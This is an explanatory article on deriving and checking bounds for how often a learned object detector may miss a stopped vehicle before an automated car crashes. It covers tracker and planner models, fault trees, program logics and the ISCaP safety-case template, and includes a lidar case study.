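An interruption that begins at 10 m/s has to last 3.66 s to cause contact. The required duration is 2.30 s at 5 m/s and 2.27 s at 1 m/s, with a minimum of √35/3 s, or about 1.97 s, at about 2.5 m/s.

The most dangerous moment for an interruption to begin is therefore late in the approach, at about 12.5 s, when the car is rolling slowly about 8 m from the stopped vehicle. Earlier, the car has room to recover, and later it is so slow that it needs longer to cross the last few metres. An interruption that begins at the start would have to last about 6.9 s to cause a collision.

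The worst case is different for impacts faster than about 5.2 m/s, because the car hits the stopped vehicle while braking is still interrupted. For such an impact at speed v, the interruption begins when the car's speed is u = √((v² − 10)/2) and lasts v − u seconds.

### How severe the crash could be

A touch at walking pace is not the same as a crash at 50 km/h, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort impacts into the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0, the lowest, to S3. They take the speed limits of the classes from a statistical model of real crashes and calculate the shortest total interruption that could reach each limit:

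| Severity class | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption (s) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

The longest duration, 7.83 s, is the time the car takes to cover 117.5 m at 15 m/s without ever braking.

Each row gives the worst class that an interruption of that total length could cause, but most interruptions of that length have much less severe effects. For example, a car that doesn't brake for the first 5 s of the approach falls in the S3 row, although it can still stop by braking at 3 m/s².

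The speed limits are cautious as well. Injury depends on how abruptly the car's speed changes in the collision, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima set this change equal to the impact speed. The change is about half the impact speed if the two vehicles have the same mass, and approaches the impact speed only when the car hits something much heavier, such as a truck or a bus. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also compare the limits with another injury model, which gives a 10% risk of serious injury at an impact speed of about 8.3 m/s. This fits reasonably well with their S2 class, which begins at 7.8 m/s and corresponds to a risk above 10%. However, the classes describe the risk only to belted people in the front seats of the moving car, not to people in the stopped vehicle.

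One entry appears to be wrong. The model's equations reproduce 1.97, 2.29 and 2.76 s, but for an impact at 10.3 m/s they give 3.37 s, not 3.57 s. For example, eight seconds into a normal approach, the car is travelling at 7 m/s and is 29.5 m from the stopped vehicle. If it then accelerates at 1 m/s², it arrives 3.39 s later at 10.4 m/s, which is already in class S3. The discrepancy may be a slip in one digit, but it is unsafe because it treats some interruptions as too short to cause the most severe class of crash when they can cause one. It does not affect the 1.97 s on which the threshold of 19 is based.

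### Turning seconds into steps

Czarnecki and Kuwajima can now define the hazardous behaviour pattern, the class of deviations from intended driving that may lead to a crash. They define it by counting. If |ρ| is the number of steps in the set ρ, then

B(k₁, k₂) = { ρ : k₁ ≤ |ρ| ≤ k₂ }

is the set of all braking interruptions that take up at least k₁ and at most k₂ of the 150 steps, in one piece or in many. Nothing in the definition depends on when the interruptions occur. The theorem justifies this, because the worst sequence with a given total is a single interruption at the worst moment, and the threshold already allows for it.

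The upper limit for the class of possible crashes is 150, the number of steps in a normal approach. A car that never brakes reaches the stopped vehicle after about 78 steps, so the higher counts can never be reached before a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima keep 150 because how long an approach lasts depends on how often its braking is interrupted, and it is simpler to use one window for all approaches.

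Czarnecki and Kuwajima convert the lower limit of 1.97 s to 19.7 steps and round down to 19. A lower threshold flags more sequences, so rounding down can only add harmless ones, here those with exactly 19 interrupted steps. At worst, these leave the car without brakes from step 125 to step 143, and it stops 36 cm short of the stopped vehicle. If step 144 is lost as well, the car makes contact at 1.5 m/s. A threshold of 20 would therefore also have been correct, and 19 leaves a margin of one step. They describe their patterns as the tightest of this form, which is true for contact except for that one step.

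The upper limits of the severity classes should be rounded down to whole steps. Class S0 extends to 2.29 s, or 22.9 steps. If this were rounded up to 23, an interruption of 2.3 s would count as causing S0 at worst, although it can cause an impact slightly above 5.3 m/s. Class S0 should therefore end at 22 steps and the next class start at 23.

The total number of interrupted steps suits some situations better than others. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled cases such as a slower vehicle merging in front, a vehicle ahead braking hard, and a car failing to yield at a stop-controlled junction. Besides the total, they found it useful to count consecutive interrupted steps, either anywhere in the scenario or at its beginning.

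### Back through the planner

The next task is to find what the tracker must have sent the planner to make it interrupt its braking in 19 or more steps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima disconnect the tracker in the model and supply the planner's inputs directly. The planner receives the true speed in every step and the true distance in most steps. In the steps listed in ρ, it receives the ceiling value, which means "nothing there", instead of the true distance.

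The weakest precondition pattern for a class B of interruptions is then

wpp(B) = { ρ : out(ρ) ⊆ out(B) }.

Here out(ρ) is the set of acceleration curves that the planner can produce when the track is missing in the steps of ρ, and out(B) is the set of curves that result when the switch imposes the interruptions in B directly. A sequence of tracking errors ρ belongs to the pattern if every curve in out(ρ) is also in out(B). The condition compares sets because a component could respond to the same errors in more than one way. This planner is deterministic, so out(ρ) contains a single curve. The pattern has to include every sequence that meets the condition, since any sequence left out would be a cause that the analysis missed.

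For this planner the answer follows from the formula for required braking. Let R be the ceiling value. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that R is greater than 117.5 m, and the car never exceeds 15 m/s. When the track is missing, the planner therefore computes

v² / (2(R − 5)) < 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s².

Below that level the planner accelerates the car or holds its speed, which is what the switch imposes during an interruption. In every step where the track is present, the planner has the true distance and behaves as it did in the vehicle model. The two cars start at the same place and speed and have the same acceleration in step 0, so they are in the same state at step 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later step of the approach. A missing track in step k is therefore equivalent to a braking interruption in step k.

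The pattern therefore passes back through the planner unchanged:

wpp(B(k₁, k₂)) = T(k₁, k₂),

where T(k₁, k₂) is the set of all sequences in which the track is missing for between k₁ and k₂ steps. This is an exact result, with no harmless sequences added. It does depend on the simple assumptions about the planner's inputs and timing. If the car took half a second to start braking again after the track returned, each interruption would outlast the gap in the track that caused it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest lengthening the interruptions in the model by the reaction delay and starting the scenario before braking has to begin.

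The equivalence also depends on the size of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 60 m, the formula would give about 2 m/s² at full speed, and the modelled car would brake on an empty road whenever the track was missing. The equivalence would then no longer hold, and the analyst would have to look for a different pattern.

### When the speed reading is wrong too

So far the missing track has been the planner's only faulty input, but the odometry can also be wrong. The required braking is proportional to the square of the speed, so a speed reading that is about 7% too low reduces the braking by 14%. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that if this reduction lasts for the whole approach, the car starts to brake late, compensates by braking harder near the end, and overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. Even if the planner commands only half the required braking, which would take a speed reading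 about 29% too low, the overshoot is less than 2 m and the car stays clear of the stopped vehicle.

A small speed error is harmless alone, but it could use up some of the room the car needs to recover from an interruption. To account for both together, Czarnecki and Kuwajima choose a maximum speed error that they still regard as normal. They would then recalculate the 1.97 s for a car whose braking is always reduced by as much as that error would reduce it. Hazardous braking then requires a track missing for at least the recalculated time, a speed error beyond the normal range, or both.

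In their fault tree these are three separate branches, each with its own combination of events. They assume that tracking errors and speed errors are independent and that both are rare, which lets them drop the branch in which both occur and approximate the total as

P(hazardous braking) ≈ P(hazardous loss of track) + P(excessive speed error).

As at any OR gate, the sum is a valid upper bound without either assumption. The assumptions are needed only to show that it is close to the true value. Dividing the problem this way lets missed detections keep their own threshold, although it may be lower than 19.

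### What the tracker does to a missed detection

The last component on the way back to the detector is the tracker. Let zₖ be the detector's distance estimate in frame k. The tracker's keep-alive rule is

output = R, if zₖ = zₖ₋₁ = … = zₖ₋c = R,

output = the true distance, otherwise.

The constant c determines how many consecutive missed detections the tracker tolerates. Czarnecki and Kuwajima first say that the tracker drops a track after c consecutive frames without a detection, but their formula runs from zₖ back to zₖ₋c, which is c + 1 frames. If c is 9, the track disappears at the ninth miss under the description and at the tenth under the formula. They later write that the tracker compensates for c consecutive misses, which agrees with the formula. The examples below also follow the formula. The threshold of 19 is the same under either reading.

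The rule also needs a starting point, because no frames precede the first one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the imaginary earlier frames as missed, so the tracker begins without a track, and misses that start in the first frame reach the planner immediately.

With c = 9, a few sequences show how differently the tracker can treat the same number of misses:

| Sequence of missed detections | Frames missed | Steps without a track |
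|---|---|---|
| The first 19 frames | 19 | 19 |
| Three separate runs of nine, later in the approach | 27 | 0 |
| One run of 28, later in the approach | 28 | 19 |
| All but the first frame and every tenth one after it | 135 | 0 |
| The first 19 frames, then nine out of every ten | 136 | 19 |

In the fourth row, the detector reports the stopped vehicle in only 15 of 150 frames, and the car still brakes perfectly. The detections are spaced so that the tracker never goes ten frames without one.

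Czarnecki and Kuwajima call the exact cause set at the detector difficult to specify. For this one rule it is possible to write it down. Let L₀ be the length of the run of misses that starts in the first frame, or zero if there is none, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be the lengths of the later runs. The exact cause set for 19 or more interrupted steps then consists of all sequences with

L₀ + max(0, L₁ − 9) + max(0, L₂ − 9) + … ≥ 19.

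The condition is still awkward to apply. A supplier has to record the length of every run, treat the opening run differently from the rest, and know the value of c, which belongs to someone else's tracker and may change with the next software release. A real tracker also estimates where an object is and how it moves, so whether it keeps a track may depend on more than the lengths of the runs, in which case there may be no formula of this kind.

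### The step from cause to implication

The wider pattern needs only one property of the tracker, which is that every step without a track is also a frame with a missed detection. If the track is missing in step k, the rule requires all the estimates from zₖ₋c to zₖ to equal R, so zₖ equals R. Since the stopped vehicle is within range, the detector must have missed it in frame k. The number of missed detections is therefore at least as large as the number of steps without a track.

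The proof doesn't use the value of c, so the ambiguity in the rule doesn't affect it. The proof would also work for a more elaborate tracker that never loses a vehicle in a frame where the detector reports it. Some trackers violate this condition, such as those that wait for several detections before accepting a new object.

No higher threshold would work for this step. In the first row of the table, 19 missed detections produce 19 steps without a track, so a threshold of 20 would exclude a member of the exact cause set.

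The last row of the table shows why the detector's pattern cannot keep an upper limit such as 35. For interruptions of 19 to 35 steps, the pattern at the planner is T(19, 35). The sequence in that row has 136 missed detections, but the tracker hides 117 of them, so the sequence interrupts braking in exactly 19 steps and belongs to the exact cause set.

With M(k₁, k₂) for the set of all sequences with between k₁ and k₂ missed detections, the derivation for any collision is now complete:

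collision ⇒ B(19, 150) ⇔ T(19, 150) ⇒ M(19, 150).

The left-hand implication comes from the car's motion, the equivalence from the planner, and the right-hand implication from the tracker. The contrapositive of the chain gives the result Czarnecki and Kuwajima wanted. In this model, the detector can miss the stopped vehicle in any 18 or fewer of the 150 frames (12%) without causing a collision.

### Thresholds for severe crashes

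The same chain gives a threshold for each severity class, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima give two different thresholds for S3. For braking interruptions, they convert 3.57 s to 35 steps and add one, concluding that an S3 crash is impossible with fewer than 36 interrupted steps. Later, for missed detections, they leave out the added step and conclude that an S3 crash is impossible with fewer than 35 missed detections.

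The equations give 3.37 s, not 3.57 s, so both thresholds are too high. An interruption of 34 steps, or 3.4 s, that begins 8 s into the approach is already long enough for an impact at 10.4 m/s, so the threshold should be 34. If the limit were 3.57 s, both thresholds would be safe, because an interruption of 35 steps would last only 3.5 s, and a threshold of 35 would be one step more cautious than necessary. The thresholds are only one or two steps too high, but they still leave out dangerous sequences and therefore don't give an upper bound.

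### If the detector has already found the vehicle

The worst cases at the two ends of the derivation cannot occur together. The most damaging interruption begins after 12.5 s, when the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s. The car would not have slowed unless the tracker already had a track, so the tracker would mask the first nine misses. A run of misses gets through the tracker in full only at the start of the approach, where it does the least harm. After 19 misses there, the car needs to brake at only about 1.34 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

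An analyst who assumes that the detector reports the vehicle in the first frame can therefore add nine to the threshold, raising it to 28. When c is 9, an actual collision in this model takes at least 29 misses, for example an unbroken run from frame 116 to frame 144.

*The missing link* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, makes this addition. It analyses a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and accelerates at 3.02 m/s² when its braking is interrupted, three times as hard as the car in the example here. Physics and simulation together give a worst case of a single interruption of 0.48 s, or five frames, beginning 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a hazardous interruption takes at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed detections. *The missing link* does not require the 14 to be consecutive, because some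 non-consecutive sequences of misses are hazardous too.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses this scenario and its two numbers, nine misses to lose the track and five more to cause a crash. It uses a much wider condition, which counts even one missed detection as hazardous if the missed car is inside a region of interest. That condition also holds before every crash that missed detections of such a car can cause, but it flags any approach in which the detector misses the car in a single frame.

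## Checking that the bound is sound

According to the derivation, a collision in the model takes at least 19 missed detections. A mistake at any step could leave dangerous sequences outside the pattern, and the result would look just as convincing, so someone has to check each step before a carmaker relies on the number.

### Soundness and conservativeness

An over-approximation is *sound* if it leaves out no hazardous case. If H is the exact cause set and P is the pattern that replaces it, soundness means

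H ⊆ P,

or, written as an implication, that every hazardous sequence fits the pattern. *The missing link* states this condition for one scenario and one detector. Of all the drives that the detector can produce in the scenario, every one that ends in a crash caused by misperception must fit the pattern. Limiting the condition to one detector makes it easier to meet, but a pattern that is sound for today's detector may then be unsound after retraining. The braking pattern avoids this problem because its derivation allows for every possible sequence of misses.

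The definition puts no limit on the number of harmless sequences in P. The pattern "anything happens", or M(0, 150), is sound because it contains all 2¹⁵⁰ sequences, but it gives a useless bound of 1. *Precondition Inference via Partitioning of Initial States* (2018) gives a similar case from programming. Its algorithm over-approximates the starting states that can end safely, and separately those that can end unsafely. For one small program, both sets at first contain every starting state, so removing the possibly unsafe states from the possibly safe ones leaves no state that is certain to be safe. The paper describes this result as valid but uninteresting.

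Soundness is a property of the pattern, whereas *conservative* describes an estimate or assumption that can only overstate the danger. Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* that analysts who treat the causes of a fault as either present or absent usually assume the worst case, and so reach conservative conclusions.

A bound needs a pattern that covers every crash and an estimate of that pattern's probability that is not too low. A supplier who estimates the probability of a sound pattern from recordings made on clear summer days will probably get too low a figure. A pattern of "at least 25 interrupted steps" leaves out crashes that take only 20, however cautiously its probability is estimated. An assumption can also be conservative for one hazard and not for another. Assuming that the car accelerates whenever it fails to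 brake exaggerates the danger to the vehicle ahead but understates the danger from a vehicle following close behind.

### Several over-approximations in a row

If H ⊆ P and P ⊆ Q, then H ⊆ Q, so an analyst can widen a pattern as often as necessary. But the analyst also works backwards through components between widenings, and those steps must preserve containment too. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, lists this as a property of weakest preconditions. If P implies Q, then the weakest precondition of P implies that of Q. He also defines the weakest precondition of two programs in sequence as the first program's weakest precondition for satisfying the second program's weakest precondition, so an analyst can treat one component at a time. The formula in MoSAFE preserves containment as well, because a larger set of interruptions can only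 admit more error sequences.

Suppose the analyst replaces "at least 19 interrupted steps" with "at least 15" to have a round number. Working back through the planner, this becomes at least 15 steps without a track, and then, through the tracker, at least 15 missed detections. The result is still sound, but it flags more harmless sequences, and no later step of the analysis removes them.

A false link breaks the proof even if the conclusion is true. If the analyst had mistakenly started from 25 interrupted steps and later widened the detector's pattern to 15 missed detections, the final pattern would still contain every collision. But the argument would not prove this, and nobody could use it to work out how far the 15 could safely be raised again.

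### The direction of the implication

A condition that guarantees the hazard gives a lower bound on its probability, not an upper bound. The car in the example is certain to crash if the detector misses the stopped vehicle in all of the first 70 frames. If this happens on one approach in a million, crashes are at least that frequent, but they could be far more frequent because other patterns of misses also cause them. A run of misses from frame 116 to frame 144 ends in a collision without meeting the condition. Analysts can easily mistake the lower bound for an upper bound when they build a pattern from recorded crashes, because each crash adds another sufficient condition.

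Programmers use such lower bounds on purpose to look for bugs. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic (2020) is a system for proving that errors in a program really can occur. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) contrasts it with Hoare logic, the classic system for proving programs correct, which over-approximates what a program can do to show that certain executions never happen. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) derives an incorrectness logic from a general framework by reversing the order of set inclusion. In one example, it refutes the requirement "x is never 2" by proving that a program started with 0 or 999 can produce 0, 2 and 1000. A single bad value refutes the requirement, so the proof need not find others.

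Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (2023), in *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*, compare four logics by the containment that each one requires. With P as a pattern of missed detections and Q as the hazardous outcomes, the four amount to this:

| Logic | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Hoare logic | Every sequence in P leads only to outcomes in Q |
| Incorrectness logic | Every outcome in Q can arise from some sequence in P |
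| Necessary conditions | Every sequence that can lead to Q is in P |
| Sufficient incorrectness logic | Every sequence in P can lead to Q |

Only the necessary conditions give an upper bound on the probability of the hazard. Incorrectness logic comes close, but it requires P to contain only at least one sequence for each outcome, and several sequences can have the same outcome. For example, a run of misses from frame 116 to frame 144 causes the same crash whether or not the detector also misses frame 50, because the tracker masks that single miss. A P that contained only one of these two sequences would satisfy incorrectness logic.

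Ascari and colleagues also prove that P is a necessary condition for Q exactly when one can prove in Hoare logic that every run that starts outside P ends outside Q. An engineer can therefore use established methods for proving programs correct. In the example, the engineer would prove that the car always stops in time when the detector misses 18 frames or fewer.

### Hazards that are possible but not certain

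A weakest precondition, as Dijkstra defines it, contains the starting states from which a program is guaranteed to produce a given result. A programmer wants this guarantee for a desired result, but an analyst looking for hazards needs every state from which the result is possible. The two sets can differ if the program is non-deterministic, meaning it can respond to the same input in more than one way.

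Suppose a program nondeterministically sets x to 0 or 1, and 1 is hazardous. No starting state guarantees the hazard, so the hazard's weakest precondition is "false". Under the rule for software fault trees, a hazard with a false weakest precondition can never occur, so this program would be classified as safe even though it could set x to 1 on any run. Dijkstra's properties of weakest preconditions distinguish deterministic programs from nondeterministic ones like this. If a deterministic program guarantees "P or Q" from some starting state, it must guarantee P or guarantee Q from that state. This program guarantees that x will be 0 or 1 without guaranteeing either value.

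MoSAFE's condition, out(ρ) ⊆ out(B), has the same limitation, because it admits only sequences whose every outcome is hazardous. It gives the exact cause set in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's deterministic model, but for a non-deterministic component the analyst needs the sequences with at least one hazardous outcome:

out(ρ) ∩ out(B) ≠ ∅.

Suppose that after the track returns, the planner takes zero, one or two steps to resume braking, depending on the timing of two programs. The track is missing for 18 steps, from step 125 to step 142. The car stops in time if the planner reacts at once, but with a two-step delay it loses 20 steps of braking and hits the stopped vehicle at 1.5 m/s. MoSAFE's formula excludes this sequence because one of its possible outcomes is harmless, and the threshold stays at 19 as if there were no delay.

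Real driving software can respond differently to the same perception errors. When Czarnecki and Kuwajima repeatedly injected the same sequence of 24 consecutive missed detections into a simulated vehicle, it crashed in 17% of the simulations. An analysis that counted only sequences certain to cause a crash would classify this one as harmless.

The mistake is easier to make because two different notions share the abbreviation wpp. One is MoSAFE's weakest precondition pattern. The other is the "weakest possible precondition", which collects the inputs that *may* lead to a result. *LOUD* (2024), a paper on synthesising program specifications, reports that O'Hearn suggests using this second notion, which goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare.

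"Necessary" is also ambiguous, because a condition can be necessary for safety or for the hazard. In *Automatic inference of necessary preconditions*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) define sufficient and necessary preconditions in terms of correctness. If a sufficient precondition holds, the function is correct, and if a necessary one fails, the function is definitely wrong. One of their examples is a function that returns the length of a list if x is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. "The list exists" is a sufficient precondition, but it also forbids the harmless call in which x is −1 and there is no list. They argue that sufficient preconditions place too large a burden on the function's callers, and that automatic tools should infer only necessary ones.

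A safety analyst has to accept that a sufficient precondition can forbid harmless calls. "At most 18 missed detections" is a sufficient precondition for stopping safely, and the harmless calls it forbids correspond to spurious hazards. A necessary precondition for correctness can rule out only inputs that are certain to fail, so an input that fails on some runs can still satisfy it.

### When the tracker adds misses

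The step from the tracker back to the detector fails if the tracker waits for several detections before it accepts a new object. Suppose it needs two in a row, so that one false detection does not make the car brake, and the detector produces these six frames:

miss, hit, miss, hit, miss, hit

The detector misses the vehicle in three frames, but the tracker has no track in any of the six because it never receives two hits in a row. If this pattern continues for the whole approach, the car never brakes, even though the detector reports the vehicle in every other frame.

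A stricter rule can cause a crash with fewer missed frames than the threshold of 19. Suppose the tracker tolerates nine misses but needs three consecutive detections to accept an object, including one it has just dropped. The detector misses frames 116 to 125, and the tracker drops the vehicle at the tenth miss. The detector then misses every third frame from 128 to 143, bringing the total to 16 misses. The tracker doesn't get three consecutive detections until frame 146, so the car loses 21 steps of braking and hits the stopped vehicle at about 3.2 m/s.

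The analyst can repair the bound by rederiving it from the real rule. If the tracker needs two hits, each miss can remove the track from at most two steps, and the first frame can lack a track without any miss, so 19 steps without a track require at least nine misses. If the tracker needs three hits, they require at least six. Both thresholds are sound, but they flag many more harmless sequences than a threshold of 19 does.

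### Complements in the fault tree

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's fault tree for combined tracking and speed errors has these three branches:

| Branch | Tracking errors | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking alone | Hazardous | Within the normal range |
| Speed alone | Safe | Outside the normal range |
| Both | Hazardous | Outside the normal range |

The tree omits the combination of safe tracking errors and a normal speed error, which is sound only if that combination is harmless. Suppose an engineer accepts speed readings up to 7% too low but keeps the old tracking threshold of 19 instead of recalculating it. A car with that error can lose 17 steps of braking when travelling at 3.5 m/s, about 8.3 m from the stopped vehicle, and it then crashes at about 3.6 m/s. None of the three branches covers this crash. By the vehicle model's equations, the shortest dangerous interruption for this car is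 about 1.56 s instead of 1.97 s, so the threshold should be 15.

The terms "safe" and "within the normal range" cause another difficulty because they are complements of the hazardous patterns, so widening a pattern shrinks its complement. The tree in the paper stops at the tracker's output, but an analyst who extends it to the detector will want to replace "hazardous tracking errors" with "at least 19 missed detections". "Safe tracking errors" then becomes "at most 18 missed detections", which leaves out every approach in which a flickering detector misses 19 or more times without harm.

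Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 1,000 approaches, one has hazardous tracking errors, 200 have at least 19 missed detections, and 10 have an excessive speed error. Suppose also that speed errors are independent of the others. The "speed alone" branch should contain 10 × 0.999 = 9.99 approaches, but after the widening it contains 10 × 0.8 = 8. A speed sensor with a limit of 9 for this branch would pass when it should fail. The missing approaches are now in the "both" branch, which has grown from 0.01 to 2, so the analyst can no longer drop that branch as negligible.

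The analyst can fix this by also widening the complement to the pattern "anything happens". If "any tracking errors" replaces "safe tracking errors", the "speed alone" branch contains all 10 approaches with an excessive speed error. Doing the same for the normal speed errors leaves a tree with no complements. Either hazardous pattern is then enough for the top event, so the "both" branch is redundant.

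### Adding and multiplying probabilities

Adding the probabilities in that simpler tree is safe even if the errors are not independent, but multiplying them is not. For example, snow might hide the vehicle ahead and make the wheels slip under braking, so that a wheel sensor reads too low a speed. Suppose it snows on 1% of approaches, and each kind of error occurs on 10% of those approaches and on no others. Each error then has a probability of 0.001, and multiplying them gives a one-in-a-million probability of both. But even if the errors are independent while it is snowing, the true probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If they always occur together, it is one in 1,000. In all these cases, the sum, 0.002, is a valid bound on the probability of at least one error.

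An analyst can avoid multiplying probabilities in the braking example, but not when the safety argument relies on redundancy, because that argument depends on the two sensors rarely failing together. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that simultaneous failures need explicit modelling, and suggest a single error pattern over both inputs, such as the camera and the lidar missing detections at the same time. Engineers can then measure the probability of that pattern in joint recordings from the two sensors. Without such measurements or good evidence of independence, the only safe bound on the probability of both failing together is the smaller of their separate probabilities.

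### What the model leaves out

Every containment so far is a statement about a model. In the example, the planner resumes braking as soon as the track returns. Suppose instead that the brakes release at once but need half a second to take hold again, while the car continues to accelerate. If the track is missing only in steps 125, 131, 137 and 143, each loss removes six steps of braking, and the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 4.7 m/s after a total of four steps without a track. A single gap of four steps would remove only nine steps of braking. The theorem that one long interruption is worse than several short ones still holds for interruptions in braking, but no longer for interruptions in the track. The keep-alive rule would prevent this sequence, since losing the track four times takes at least 40 missed detections, but the threshold of 19 at the planner's input would be wrong.

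The model also assumes that the distance is correct whenever the tracker has a track. If the measured distance is always 6 m too long, the planner plans a stop beyond the rear of the stopped vehicle, and the car hits the vehicle at 1.4 m/s even though the detector has not missed a frame. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's fault tree could include such errors as another cause of insufficient braking, but counting missed detections cannot reveal them.

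Some hazards involve different behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking, which may cause a vehicle behind to hit the car, and unintended acceleration while following another vehicle. They analyse each behaviour in its own scenario, and their safety case reserves part of the permitted crash rate for scenarios the analysts have overlooked. They say overlooked behaviours need a similar estimate.

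The allowance for situations nobody has thought of is hard to quantify. *The missing link* suggests starting from a list of pre-crash scenarios by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for the allowance. The paper acknowledges that this approach leaves out unreported crashes and assumes that data on human drivers also apply to automated ones. That assumption seems doubtful, since an automated car that fails to detect a plainly visible vehicle may crash in situations that people handle easily. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so an analyst would need a crash rate to turn it into a limit per kilometre.

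More modelling will not close this gap. Sun and colleagues observe that models help to organise hazards and trace them through a design, but that identifying hazards depends heavily on experts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose using each more realistic kind of test to check the assumptions of the previous one. Simulation checks the model, closed-course tests check the simulation, and driving on public roads serves mainly to discover new scenarios and collect data.

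### What a reviewer should ask to see

Soundness is therefore relative to a model, and a reviewer has to examine the model as well as the proof. *The missing link* suggests simulating randomly chosen approaches and checking that every crash fits the pattern. A single crash outside the pattern refutes the bound, but random approaches may never include the rare sequence that causes one. It therefore makes sense to also test sequences just below the threshold, with 18 misses arranged as badly as possible for the particular tracker and planner.

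Beyond the results of such tests, a reviewer of the braking example should ask for:

- each implication in writing, from the hazard to the pattern, with the scenario, time window and assumptions under which it holds;
- the range of responses each component can have to the same input, and proof that the analysis includes sequences that are hazardous on only some runs;
- the rules by which the tracker in the production software accepts and drops objects, and a fresh derivation whenever they change;
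- every place in the fault tree where a complement appears, and what happened to it when the analyst widened the original pattern;
- the evidence of independence behind every multiplication;
- measured reaction delays, distance errors and speed errors, next to the values in the model;
- the list of behaviours and scenarios that the analysts considered, and the source of the allowance for those they missed.

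## Setting a permitted error rate for a learned detector

Working backwards from a collision leads to the pattern "at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames" at the detector's output. The next step back would be to find the images or lidar scans that make the detector produce this pattern. The neural network is a formula, like the planner, but a missed detection is a mismatch between the network's output and what is on the road, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a stopped vehicle. Engineers know this only for recorded frames that someone has labelled.

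The analyst therefore switches here from deriving to measuring. Replacing the network with a set of possible outputs would allow further proofs but would not give a probability. Czarnecki and Kuwajima turn the pattern into a requirement on the detector by limiting how often it may occur. To choose the limit, the analyst has to know how the pattern's frequency relates to the crash rate the carmaker can accept.

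### The claims in ISCaP

*The missing link* sets out this relation in a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which connects the safety case for the whole vehicle to the safety case for a single perception component. The template follows computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that the internal steps of a safety case should be deductive, so that engineers generalise from test results only in the lowest-level claims. Almost every claim in ISCaP is an upper bound on a probability, and arithmetic connects the bounds.

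The top claim limits the probability that the detector's errors cause a crash, assuming that all other components work as designed. ISCaP divides these crashes by scenario, pairs each scenario with a pattern of errors, and adds a residual for crashes that fit none of the pairs. For one pair, the ordinary rule for conditional probability gives

P(crash, pattern and scenario) = P(crash | pattern, scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario).

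The three factors are the crash rate, the pattern rate and the exposure. Retraining the detector normally changes only the pattern rate. It might also change the exposure if the car avoids busy roads because its detector is known to do badly there.

The product covers only crashes in which the pattern occurs. ISCaP therefore has a separate claim that the pattern is necessary for a crash, or

P(crash | scenario, no pattern) = 0.

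This is the soundness condition, written as a probability. Suppose the pattern occurs on one approach in 10,000, and another one in 10,000 ends in a crash without the pattern. The true crash rate could then be twice the calculated bound, and counting occurrences of the pattern would not reveal the problem.

An engineer could estimate the crash rate by simulating many approaches with randomly chosen error sequences that fit the pattern and counting the crashes. Setting the crash rate to 1, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do in their safety case, avoids this work. But it overstates the risk if the pattern contains spurious hazards, and the detector's supplier must then meet a stricter error limit than necessary. If simulations showed that at most one in ten occurrences of the pattern ends in a crash, the supplier could be allowed ten times as many occurrences.

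An analyst can use the template to estimate a crash rate from test results, or work backwards from an accepted crash rate to set a permitted error rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a carmaker accepts one crash per million kilometres in the braking scenario, and that the car approaches a stopped vehicle once every 10 km. The carmaker then accepts one crash per 100,000 approaches. If the analyst sets the template's crash rate to 1, counting every approach with 19 or more missed detections as a crash, the detector may miss that many on at most one approach in 100,000.

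### A lidar detector and a stopped car

*The missing link* tries out the template on PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar scans. The test data come from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The hazardous pattern is at least 14 missed detections, and an approach from 40 km/h lasts at most 55 frames.

ISCaP also divides each scenario by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion. The case study uses one such condition, crowded scenes, which it defines as scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m. It tests the detector on single frames with a car ahead, whether stopped or moving, and then calculates the probability of the pattern as if misses in different frames were independent:

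| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share, from a 99% confidence interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the last row gives a pattern rate of 0.0000998, or about one approach in 10,000. The case study assumes that intersections are 500 m apart and that there is a stopped car at each one. The approaching car travels 1.11 m per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an approach, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. Multiplying the pattern rate by this exposure and a crash rate of 1 gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, plus a residual that the case study leaves open.

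In more familiar units, the bound is one crash in about 5,000 km, or 0.008 crashes per hour at 40 km/h. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a vehicle would need fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour to match the average driver in Germany. The bound is about 800 times that rate. The detector may be much safer than the bound, but the case study does not show that it is.

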